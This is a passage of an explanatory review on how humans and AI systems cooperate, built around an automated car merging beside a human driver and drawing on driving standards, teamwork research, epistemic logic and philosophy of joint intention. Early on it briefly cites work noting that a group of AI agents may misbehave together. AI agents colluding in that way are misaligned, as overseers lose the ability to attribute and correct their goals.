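# Layers of cooperation in human-AI teams: awareness, intentions, conflict resolution and strategy

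## What does cooperation require, and in what order?

Human-AI cooperation is work in which people and AI systems affect the results of each other's actions. Examples include an automated car driving among human drivers and a programmer supervising several coding agents. Engineers, psychologists and economists all study it, often using different words for much the same things. They often ask what the partners have to share before their actions fit together. Four candidates, each a layer of cooperation, are an awareness of the situation, their intentions, a way to settle conflicts between plans, and a strategy.

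An agent is a person or an AI system that perceives, decides and acts. The boundary between one agent and the next is usually obvious with people but can be unclear with AI. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that when a group of AI agents misbehaves together, the goal may belong to the group, or each member may be reasoning for itself. A car is an easier case. It follows one path at a time, so treating it as a single agent does little harm.

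A mixed team has at least one person and at least one AI agent whose tasks depend on each other. Joint action is action by two or more agents whose result depends on how their actions fit together. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of two musicians who are not playing a duet because they are playing the same piece in different rooms. Klein and colleagues also require the parties to intend to work together. Strangers driving on a motorway barely meet this requirement, since they have no common goal beyond self-protection and no plan to carry out. Klein and colleagues still count their driving as coordination, and it also fits the wider definition of joint action above.

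Many writers use "coordination" and "cooperation" as synonyms, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, distinguish them with a road example. Drivers coordinate by all using the same side of the road. They cooperate when they keep to that side even though one of them could sometimes gain by crossing over to overtake. Coordination means fitting activities together, while cooperation concerns whether each agent has a reason to do its part. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), however, counts resolving conflicting interests as part of coordination.

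*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction between failures, using "miscoordination" for those among agents with roughly the same objectives and "conflict" for those among agents with mixed motives. For the four layers, it works better to define conflict more broadly, as a state in which the agents cannot act on all their plans, goals or beliefs together. In this sense, two drivers can be in conflict for a few seconds even if both only want a smooth journey.

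The most workable definition of cooperation comes from the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, summarises its two minimum conditions. First, each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's activity. Second, each tries to manage that interference to make the individual activities, or the common task if there is one, easier. The definition suits traffic because it doesn't require a common goal.

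### One merge, four layers

Suppose an automated car is on a slip road that ends in 150 metres. A person is driving slightly behind it in the lane it has to join. Both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second, so the car has six seconds to move in front, drop behind or brake. Both need the same piece of lane at about the same time, which is enough to meet Hoc's first condition.

Shared situational awareness is a compatible understanding of the facts that bear on more than one agent's task. The car's software needs estimates of the other vehicle's position and speed. The driver needs to have seen the car and to realise that its lane is ending. Neither needs the other's whole picture, but some of the relevant facts are about the other party. The car's planner may model the road perfectly and still be wrong about the driver if it assumes that she has seen the car while she is looking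 in her mirror.

Then come intentions. For the car, an intention is a planned trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point. For the driver it may be no more than a readiness to ease off. Intent sharing means telling others what one plans to do without asking for their agreement, and an ordinary indicator light is enough for that. (A joint intention, in which the two commit themselves to doing the merge together, is a stronger thing.)

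Both sides can know the facts and each other's plans and still be heading for the same spot. They then need a way to settle who goes first. Without one, they may crash, or each may wait for the other. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) describes two automated cars whose paths cross at an intersection without signals. Separate safety systems stop each car in time, but then both cars wait, because neither has a view of the whole scene to work out who should yield. The same thing can happen on the slip road if the driver slows to let the car in while the car slows to drop behind her.

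A shared strategy is a set of compatible rules for choosing actions across many situations, rather than one agreed plan. If the driver expects whichever vehicle is ahead at the end of the slip road to go first, and the car's planner follows the same rule, they have little left to settle in this merge. They can apply the same rule to later merges, even in the rain or with a lorry behind. The rules can differ as long as they lead to compatible actions. The merge works if one side goes and the other yields, but if both yield, they are deadlocked again.

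### The four classes of SAE J3216

The clearest published ordering comes from SAE International, the engineering society that also defined the levels of driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, 2021) covers cooperation through machine-to-machine messages among vehicles, roadside equipment and devices that people carry. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, lists that edition's Classes A to D in order of "increasing amount of cooperation". The definitions predate 2021, since that year's update only improved the graphics (SAE, 2021).

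In Class A, status sharing, the sender transmits its own state and what it perceives, and receivers may use or ignore this information. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) summarises this as "Here I am, and here is what I see." For example, a roadside unit might report a pedestrian approaching a crossing. In the merge, the automated car would broadcast its position and speed, and the human-driven car could do the same if it had a suitable device.

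Class B, intent sharing, adds information about planned actions ("This is what I plan to do"). The merging car now also broadcasts its planned lane change. Receivers still have no duty to respond, and everyone must keep driving competently whatever the others do. Human drivers can take part, as they can in Class A, but FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) notes that turn signals and hand gestures, the ordinary ways drivers show their intentions, are outside the standard's scope.

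Class C is agreement seeking, or "Let's do this together." According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), the difference from Class B is that a message may now contain a plan for the receiver, who can accept or reject it. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) has a protocol in which the step from B to C is easy to see:

1. By default, each vehicle broadcasts its planned trajectory at least once a second.
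2. A vehicle that wants to coordinate a manoeuvre exchanges a request, a response and a confirmation with another.
3. While they carry out the manoeuvre, both send status messages every 100 milliseconds.
4. Both then go back to broadcasting their own plans.

Circumstances may keep an agent from following an accepted plan, and each agent must still drive competently regardless of what the others do.

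In Class D, prescriptive cooperation ("I will do as directed"), a transport authority or fleet operations centre directs a specific action and the receiver performs it. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), this relies on an earlier understanding that the receiver will obey such commands in particular circumstances, and does not require the receiver to be willing to cooperate. At a merge, roadside equipment might direct one automated vehicle to open a gap and another to move into it.

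| Class | What passes between the agents | Closest layer | Can a person driving manually take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Present state and perceptions | Awareness | Yes |
| B: intent sharing | The sender's own plan | Intentions | Yes |
| C: agreement seeking | Proposals, acceptances, refusals | Conflict resolution | SAE leaves this case aside |
| D: prescriptive | A directive | Conflict resolution, from outside | No |

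The first three classes match the first three layers fairly well. The main difference is that the classes describe messages, while the layers describe what the agents end up sharing. Broadcasting a position contributes to awareness only if the receiver takes it in, so FAME states that status sharing "may" enhance situational awareness.

Class D occupies the same position as the fourth layer but does not match it, because obeying a directive is different from sharing a strategy. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, automated cars send their states and planned trajectories to a roadside unit, which checks them for hazards and returns a replacement trajectory to each car it has flagged as unsafe. The cars' own driving software remains a black box. Across seven driving systems on the InterDrive benchmark, this reduced safety violations by an average of 87.80%. But it did not change the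 rules by which each car chooses its actions, so two cars that clash at one junction may clash again at the next one without a roadside unit. The directing body's goals may also differ from those of the vehicles. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) contrasts cooperative systems that prioritize traffic throughput with individual vehicles that balance safety, comfort and efficiency. A rule to comply whenever the authority issues a command does cover many situations, but it does not help either vehicle predict what the other will do when no command arrives.

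The other mismatch concerns people. In Class C, SAE does not consider planning for devices that have no direct control over the vehicle, which rules out a car with a person steering. In Class D such devices cannot take part at all. According to FAME's entry, authorities may also be able to direct "any relevant traffic participants", which is hard to reconcile with this exclusion. The exclusion also covers partial automation. In a table that VSI Labs' *Cooperative Driving Automation* (2023) takes from J3216, Classes C and D do not apply at Levels 1 and 2, where a human supervises and may override any intent the car has shared. The reason seems to be that a communication device cannot guarantee what the driver will do. People do reach agreements at merges, with a wave or a flash of the headlights, but in the running example the standard offers nothing beyond Class B, so the driver and the car's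 planner are left to work out who goes first.

SAE revised J3216 in April 2025 and kept its title. Under the new scope statement, vehicles may still share their state or intent, or seek agreement on a plan, such as a coordinated merge (SAE, 2025). Wang and colleagues still used all four classes in November 2026, though they cite the 2020 edition. The scheme therefore appears to be intact, even if the wording of individual definitions may have changed.

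The 2025 scope of J3216 omits a sentence from the 2021 edition that excluded "strategic functions" such as trip scheduling and the choice of destinations. This does not mean that J3216 now covers shared strategy. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) sets out SAE's vocabulary, in which strategic functions concern the destination and general route, tactical functions concern the response to objects and events, and operational functions concern steering, acceleration and braking. Under these definitions, rules for how to treat other drivers at a merge would be tactical.

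### Levels and requirements from research on teams

Hoc (2001), in *Towards a cognitive approach to human-machine cooperation in dynamic situations*, started from what cooperating agents do, and his order looks quite different. Rauffet lists three levels:

- Cooperation in action is the short-term work of detecting, anticipating and resolving interference. The driver lifts her foot as the gap closes.
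- Cooperation in planning maintains a common frame of reference, which includes a common objective, a common plan and a division of functions. Both sides treat the car as the one that goes first.
- Meta-cooperation builds a common code of communication and models of oneself and the partner. After months among such cars, the driver has learned that they leave long gaps and never force their way in.

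Here conflict resolution, the third of the four layers, is at the lowest level. Awareness and intentions mostly belong to the middle level. Meta-cooperation is closest to a shared strategy, although a good model of one's partner is not the same as a set of compatible rules. Each higher level is further from the immediate action and takes more experience to reach. Meta-cooperation draws on knowledge that emerged at the lower levels and in turn makes the work at those levels easier.

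Alongside these levels, Rauffet distinguishes know-how, the ability to do the task, from know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to work with others on it. Know-how-to-cooperate includes observing, modelling and communicating with the other agents. An automated car could be excellent at keeping its lane but poor at all of these. In *Agent's Cooperation Levels to Enhance Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), Tula, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues used a similar distinction to design a team of one human, one assistant system and two robots, and arrived at four levels of cooperation. The number of levels seems to depend at least partly on what the designer needs them for.

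Klein and colleagues describe requirements for cooperation, whereas Hoc describes levels. They studied relay races, driving in traffic and high-school football coaching to find what these had in common. The foundation is the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to take part and do one's share of the coordinating. It commits the parties to relax some short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, which may be individual. Drivers, for example, give way to one another because each wants to get home safely. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to leave the compact, and can signal this with hazard lights.

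To cooperate, the parties must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well. They also need common ground, meaning the relevant mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and must keep testing and repairing it as they go. Finally, they must be able to redirect each other when conditions change. At the merge, the driver must be able to predict that the car will accelerate, both must assume that the slip road ends, and each must respond if the other signals a change of plan.

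Common ground corresponds roughly to awareness, but it also includes conventions, which are part of strategy. Predictability can come from a declared intention or a known rule. Redirection has no exact counterpart. It is closest to Class D, but direction there runs one way, and Klein and colleagues want it to run both ways. In J3216, agreement first appears in Class C, as agreement on a specific action, whereas the Basic Compact is a general agreement to work together and comes before everything else.

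### Disclosure and dependence

These schemes disagree partly because "order" can refer either to how much the agents disclose or to what logically depends on what.

In J3216, the sender reveals more at each step from Class A to Class C: where it is, then what it plans, then what it would like others to do. At Class D, the receiver gives up more control. Designers do not have to add the classes one at a time. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge that infrastructure directs, a Class D function, with support from either Class A or Class C messages among the vehicles. The division into classes is also partly a matter of choice. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) orders messages from awareness and event notices, through collective perception, to the exchange of intentions and manoeuvres. This order splits J3216's Class A and combines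 Classes B and C.

One layer depends on another if agents cannot have the first without the second. Herbert Clark, whose work on conversation Klein and colleagues extend, claims in *Common ground* that he and his son have to coordinate to act jointly, and that to coordinate they have to appeal to their common ground. Ranking messages cannot confirm or refute this kind of claim. The merging car can broadcast its planned path without broadcasting anything that its sensors detect, so disclosing the second layer does not require disclosing the first. But it is still an open question whether the driver can make sense of that path without having noticed that the slip road ends.

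## How do people and machines share awareness of a situation?

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for a person's understanding of what is happening around them. The engineer Mica Endsley first defined it formally in 1988, and most researchers still start from her model.

### Endsley's three levels

The model has three levels, which *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies to teams of people and AI agents. Perception means noticing the relevant things, comprehension means understanding how they affect one's goals, and projection means anticipating what will happen next. In the slip road example, the driver first has to notice the automated car. She then has to realise that its lane is ending and that it will need to move into hers. Finally, she has to foresee that the two vehicles will need the same piece of road.

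She can go wrong at any of these points. If she missed the car in her mirror, a broadcast of its position may make up for that, but she will not learn from it that the lane ends. Projection is hard to separate from the next layer up, because predicting what another agent will do usually involves guessing what it intends.

Endsley considers a team aware if every member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared awareness covers only the overlap between those jobs. When merging, for example, the driver and the car's planner both need to know where the slip road ends, how fast each vehicle is going and how big the gap is. Even then, their knowledge need not match in detail. The driver's judgement that there is room for one car is compatible enough with the planner's estimate of a 31.4-metre gap.

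People have limited attention, so telling them more than they need can overload them. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), who designed software that adds teamwork skills to autonomous military systems, want agents to work out what their teammates need and withhold the rest. An agent can wait to send relevant information until its teammate is less busy, unless the network is unreliable, in which case it should send the information whenever it can. In one of their scenarios, a commander oversees a swarm of surveillance drones that choose what to report. This keeps his workload low on a quiet day, but he knows little when something unusual happens and has to catch up quickly.

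### Measuring awareness in people and in machines

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment participants cannot predict, blank the screens, ask questions and compare the answers with the simulator's record. At the merge, they might ask the driver where the nearest vehicle on the slip road was, whether it had to change lanes, and which of the two would reach the end of the slip road first. These questions test perception, comprehension and projection in turn. To measure shared awareness, researchers can ask several team members the same questions. They need to check accuracy as well as agreement, because team members can agree on a wrong answer.

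SAGAT does not rely on people to judge their own awareness, which is useful because they rarely know what they have missed. It also avoids the circular reasoning that critics see in much talk of awareness, where an investigator infers from an error that someone lost awareness and then blames the error on that loss. But SAGAT requires pausing the task, which is impossible on a real motorway. A driver who answers every question correctly may also still brake too late. It is unclear how well awareness scores predict performance in general, because a prominent meta-analysis included only correlations that were positive and statistically significant.

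Researchers could run the same test on the car. Perception is easy to score because the car's software keeps estimates of positions and speeds, which engineers can read when the simulation is frozen. Comprehension is harder to score, because the planner may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to "my lane is ending". In that case, engineers can move the end of the slip road in the simulation and see whether the plan changes. A language model can answer the test's questions in words, but its answers may not match the information its actions depend on.

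In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people because they lack a range of responses as varied as the situations they face, the ability to reason about what would have happened under different circumstances, and an "algedonic" feedback loop of signals that work like pain and pleasure. The argument is conceptual, and at least the second premise is less convincing now that language models routinely answer questions of that kind. The paper is more convincing on a more modest point, that sharing information is not the same as sharing awareness, because two agents can interpret the same battlefield information in contradictory ways.

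A working definition of understanding is usually enough for cooperation. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) uses "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces, and makes no claim about experience. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a more precise definition of knowledge, from computer science. On its main definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the processor cannot tell apart from the actual one, given its view of events. This definition is very broad, because the processor need not have computed the fact or even be able to. It is therefore useful for proving limits, since agents cannot know a fact at all if they cannot know it even in this sense.

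### From the same data to common knowledge

Two agents can both know a fact without either knowing that the other knows it. Halpern and Moses arrange states of group knowledge in a hierarchy where each state implies the weaker ones.

| State of the group | Definition | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge, *D*φ | Someone who knew everything the members know would know φ | The car knows where its lane ends and the driver knows that a lorry ahead is slowing; only together do these facts show that there will be no room |
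| Everyone knows, *E*φ | Each member knows φ | Both know that the lane ends |
| Everyone knows that everyone knows, *E*²φ | Each member knows that *E*φ holds | Each also knows that the other has noticed |
| Common knowledge, *C*φ | *E*φ, *E*²φ, *E*³φ and so on without end | Licensed drivers know what a red light means |

The difference between the second and third rows matters at the merge. Suppose the driver has seen the car and the car has detected her, but neither has any sign that the other has noticed. If the driver and the car's planner are both cautious, both may hang back, even though they have all the facts about the road.

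Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that still higher levels can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know, and then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the first time. Without the announcement she could not reason this way, because she would not know that Bob knew anyone was muddy. It would not have helped if the father had whispered the same words to each child privately. With *k* muddy children, they need *k* levels of "everyone knows" to work out that they are muddy.

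*Common knowledge revisited* points out that common knowledge, by definition, seems to require each agent to learn infinitely many facts. In practice, people can get it in one step from an event they all witness together, like the father's announcement, or from belonging to a community with known conventions. Engineers can build conventions into machines before the machines meet, but creating the equivalent of a public announcement by sending messages is much harder.

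### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy waits. If they attack together they win, but if only one attacks, he loses. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. Suppose that on this night the messenger gets through every time:

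1. General A proposes an attack at dawn. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack yet.
2. B sends an acknowledgement. A now knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement. B now knows that A knows that B knows, but A cannot tell whether this latest message arrived.

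Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, but its sender does not know whether it arrived. Sending more messages does not help. Suppose some protocol did work, and let *n* be the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. *n* cannot be zero, because B would not have heard of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had been lost. Since the protocol guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general would then have to attack without having received it. Then *n* − 1 messages would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of *n*. Therefore, if a protocol never sends one general in alone, neither general ever attacks under it.

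Suppose, more generally, that messages may stop arriving at any point, and that an agent who hears nothing cannot rule out that all its own messages were lost. Halpern and Moses prove that communication then cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. If everyone can see the same clock, it still becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Even when delivery is certain, uncertainty about when a message will arrive can prevent common knowledge, because common knowledge has to arise for every member at the same instant.

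### What teams settle for

People and machines can still cooperate, because few tasks have requirements as strict as those of the generals' attack. Halpern and Moses describe states weaker than common knowledge that real systems can reach, such as everyone coming to know a fact eventually or within a fixed time. These are enough when the agents do not have to act at exactly the same moment. Agents can sometimes also safely act as if a fact were common knowledge, provided that they never encounter anything that contradicts this.

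Automated vehicles exchange a request, a response and a confirmation before a joint manoeuvre, following the same three steps as the generals. Sending the confirmation does not show that it arrived. The remedy is to design the manoeuvre so that a missing message does little harm. For example, a car that starts to merge and finds no gap can still drop back.

Teams can also agree on more beforehand. In another scenario that van Diggelen and colleagues analyse, a naval crew hunts mines with a swarm of underwater vehicles. Communication under water is poor, so the team must agree before the dive on how to handle unexpected situations.

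In conversation, people settle for common ground, which rests on mutual belief rather than knowledge and so may be false. Herbert Clark and the psychologist Susan Brennan called the process of establishing it "grounding". One person says something, and the other gives evidence of understanding by nodding, replying sensibly or asking a question. They stop when they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. A pilot and a controller need to be surer of a runway number than two friends do of a restaurant recommendation. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask for more.

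### A synthetic pilot on a human team

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested whether a machine could do its part in such exchanges. A crew of three flew a simulated drone mission and communicated only by text chat. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer then reports whether the picture is good. If any of these steps happens late, the drone may pass the target without a usable photograph.

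Thirty teams each flew five 40-minute drone missions. In ten teams, the pilot was a computer model built on ACT-R, a software architecture that imitates human memory and other basic mental processes. Another ten had a novice human pilot. In the last ten, the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for offering and requesting information at the right time. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) later published the comparison in a journal as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*.

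| Average per condition | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as the all-novice teams, and the 44-point gap between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). But the teams with the synthetic pilot were significantly less efficient at each target, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last.

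To measure team awareness, Cooke and colleagues introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission, and recorded whether the team dealt with them. This tests what a team does with information, whereas SAGAT tests what each member knows. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high with the expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the synthetic pilot. Teams with the synthetic pilot did worse than teams with a novice, but the difference was again not significant. However, the review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that human-autonomy teams scored significantly lower on coordinated awareness, and attributes this to synthetic agents' lack of anticipation.

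Teammates can push information by offering it before anyone asks, or pull it by asking. To push well, an agent has to anticipate what its teammate will need. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, members of twenty all-human teams gave more status updates over the missions and asked fewer questions about each other's status. The teams with the synthetic pilot gave the fewest updates of the three groups, and their questions did not become less frequent.

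Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic teams pulled information (asked for it) more than they pushed it (offered it unasked). Their counts only partly support this, because the synthetic teams also asked fewer questions than the novice teams, with 5.5 against 14.2 in the first mission and 5.8 against 7.4 in the last. The synthetic teams seem to have asked for and offered less information, and to have repeated themselves more when they did ask.

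Some of this probably reflects the technology of the time. The human members had to write their messages to a template because the model could not process ordinary chat. In four missions it stopped interacting, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. A pilot built on a current language model would not need the template. The expert condition may matter more for design, since engineers could give a machine a similar script. However, the experimenter also flew better than the novices, so the condition does not isolate the effect of the script.

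### Seeing the same board

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a newer experiment, in which 40 people each worked with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on a task adapted from research on human pairs. A Helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and typed instructions to a Worker, which had to recreate the pattern from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. Half of the people played the Helper and half the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. After a practice round, each pair did four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements, which gave them a chance to develop a shorthand.

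Pairs with a shared view of the data were more likely to recreate the pattern exactly (χ²(1) = 11.57, p < 0.001). But accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles, with or without the view.

The conversations suggest why. When human pairs lose a shared view, they usually compensate by describing things in more detail and asking more questions. In this study, the total word count hardly differed between the conditions (p = 0.65), and clarifying questions and corrections were rarer without the shared view. When one participant in the Worker role asked whether a placement was right, GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next instruction. In the shared-view condition, a human Helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction when the piece came up again in the next puzzle.

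People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. Human Helpers with a shared view used fewer words as the puzzles went on, and some Helpers without one adopted the identification numbers that GPT-4.1 used for the pieces. GPT-4.1 kept repeating long descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would have shortened them. The shared view seems to have helped mainly by letting the Helper spot mistakes. The pairs carried little over from one puzzle to the next.

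Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and another language model labelled the questions and corrections. Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, and much stronger models have since come out. The benchmark is therefore more useful for testing for common ground than for judging how well today's agents build it.

### When the record outlives its meaning

A puzzle takes minutes, whereas people and AI agents increasingly share projects that last for months, with much of the context in files that all of them can read. Researchers at Microsoft argue that such files are not enough. Lindley and colleagues introduce the term "coordination continuity" for the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. They draw on three cases:

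- A small scientific team kept a repository of notes, specifications and data definitions for people and agents. It also had an agent ask the members structured questions before starting an analysis. One question produced three different answers from three people, who had not realised that they disagreed. Much of the discussion that then settled such differences never reached the repository.
- Members of a machine-learning team believed that they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and often noticed only at the next meeting. Agents widened the gap by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.
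- The researchers' own team stored its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts where agents could consult them. The agents turned to the written goals first, but these often stayed the same while the team's thinking moved on.

From this, Lindley and colleagues derive a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, diverges and has to rebuild it. They recommend checking that understanding before a "consequential moment", rather than rebuilding it after every small divergence. Such a moment comes when someone is about to act on a record that may be out of date, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. One example is handing a half-finished analysis to a colleague. The colleague can see from the file what the agent did, but also needs to know why, what is still uncertain and whether the goal has changed since.

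These are small qualitative studies without comparison groups, and one is of the researchers' own team. Nobody has yet tested whether rebuilding at such moments prevents mistakes. But the cases show that people with access to the same files can misunderstand each other without noticing. More files may not help the agents much either. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success at tasks.

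## What makes an intention shared?

Suppose the car's planner has chosen a path in front of the driver, and the driver has seen the indicator and intends to let the car in. Each side has shared its intention with the other, but the driver can still change her mind and the planner can still switch to another path, each without telling the other. People who say "we're doing this together" usually mean something more binding.

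Sharing an intention takes more than adjusting to each other. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert: people on a crowded pavement constantly respond to each other to avoid colliding, yet they are not walking together.

### Interlocking intentions

In 1992 Michael Bratman named three features of what he calls shared cooperative activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. An ordinary motorway merge involves mutual responsiveness, because the driver already on the motorway eases off as the joining car speeds up, but it involves little commitment. The driver would be just as content if the car dropped in behind her, and she would not stop to help if it got stuck on the slip road. But if two friends were driving to the same campsite in separate cars and the one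 behind got stuck, the one in front would probably pull over and wait.

Bratman's later account explains how the intentions of separate people can add up to a shared one. He uses the example of two people who intend to travel to Boston together:

- Each intends that the two of them make the trip, and not merely that they make it themselves.
- Each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention. This rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car.
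- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way. The sub-plans can differ, but it must be possible to carry them all out.
- Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, other things being equal. Perhaps the trip would be no fun alone, or neither could manage it alone, or they have promised.
- All this is largely out in the open between them.

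Bratman argues that ordinary rational planning explains why people who share an intention help each other. A person who intends to fly to Boston has to get a ticket for their plans to be coherent. Similarly, a person who intends that they and a companion both get there has a reason to help if they know the companion is struggling with the luggage. On this view, shared intention requires only individual intentions with unusual contents, not a new kind of mental state.

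Bratman uses the fourth condition in the list to answer the objection that people can intend only what they control, and that no individual controls what "we" do. If I can count on you to keep your intention as long as I keep mine, my intention to take the trip helps settle whether we take it.

### Does acting together create obligations?

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts with an example in which Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can demand that he carry on and rebuke him for stopping, while a bystander has no obvious standing to do either. If he announces that he is going home, she may feel that he should have asked for her agreement first.

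Gilbert attributes these reactions to a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness for it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a quick example, in which one person asks "Want to X?" and the other answers "Sure". Each then owes the other their part, and neither can cancel the commitment alone unless they had an understanding that allowed it. The obligation need not be moral. Accomplices in a crime owe each other their parts in this sense, even though they ought not to carry them out.

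In Gilbert's account, Marta and José may even have private goals that conflict with the collective one. Marta might be planning to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José might be planning to complain about his knee, but they would still be walking there together. This case does not meet Bratman's conditions, which require each person to intend the joint activity.

Bratman accepts that obligations often accompany shared activity but thinks it can occur without them. He asks what two people would owe each other if one had coerced or deceived the other into taking part. He also imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist they have no obligations to each other but can still play together. Gilbert's reply, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, raises a "stability problem". People can cancel their personal intentions at will, so a shared intention built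 from these may be unstable.

Gilbert and Bratman disagree partly about which question to answer. Gilbert wants to capture the everyday idea of acting together, whereas Bratman looks for conditions sufficient to produce it. Bratman's version is easier to apply to machines, because it is unclear whether an automated car's trajectory planner can have obligations to a human driver. Engineers can still use Gilbert's observation about leaving by building in a rule against dropping a joint plan unilaterally, without deciding whether the machine has obligations.

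Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, propose a rule of this kind for computer agents. Group members may update their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with the group's decisions. If two people have agreed to make dinner together, the rule prevents one from choosing Martha's house while the other chooses Larry's. Like Bratman's model, theirs uses individual intentions, but it treats each group decision as an agreement that obliges members to update their intentions to match.

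### The duty to tell

The most exact account of partners' obligations to each other comes from computer science. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) considers two drivers, A and B, in a convoy. A leads until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does.

This is not enough. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognises his own neighbourhood, he may pull over to enjoy the view while A wonders what has happened. Even if neither happens, the possibility can still cause trouble, because when A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A has given up and make other plans.

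Levesque and colleagues solve this with a *joint persistent goal*, which they build up in steps:

1. They start with one agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that the reason *q* for pursuing it no longer holds.
2. The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to replace "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout. But if one agent privately discovers that *p* is impossible, it has to drop the goal at once, before there is any mutual belief that *p* is impossible. The mutual goal then ends earlier than the definition allows.
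3. Letting everyone drop the goal as soon as mutual belief in it disappears would be no better. Any doubt about the partner would dissolve the agreement.
4. The solution is a weaker requirement on each member. An agent has *p* as a *weak goal* if it is still trying to achieve *p*, or if it believes that *p* is already true or impossible and wants to make this mutually believed.
5. Two agents then have a joint persistent goal if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true, mutually believe that both want it, and will go on mutually believing that each has it as at least a weak goal. This lasts until they mutually believe that *p* is true, impossible or no longer relevant because *q* is false.

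The duty to tell follows from the weak goal. An agent that privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible stops pursuing it but must still tell its partner. Under the 1990 definition, the agent has no such duty if it privately discovers that the goal has become irrelevant, but later versions add one.

At the merge, suppose the driver flashes her headlights and the car answers with an external light, and both treat this as an agreement that the car will go first. Without a duty to tell, the agreement can fail in several ways:

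- **Impossible.** A van closes up behind the driver, so she can no longer slow down safely. She stops making room, while the car continues towards a gap that will not open.
- **Irrelevant.** The car receives a map update showing that the slip road continues as an extra lane. It stays where it is, and the driver goes on holding up the traffic behind her for nothing.
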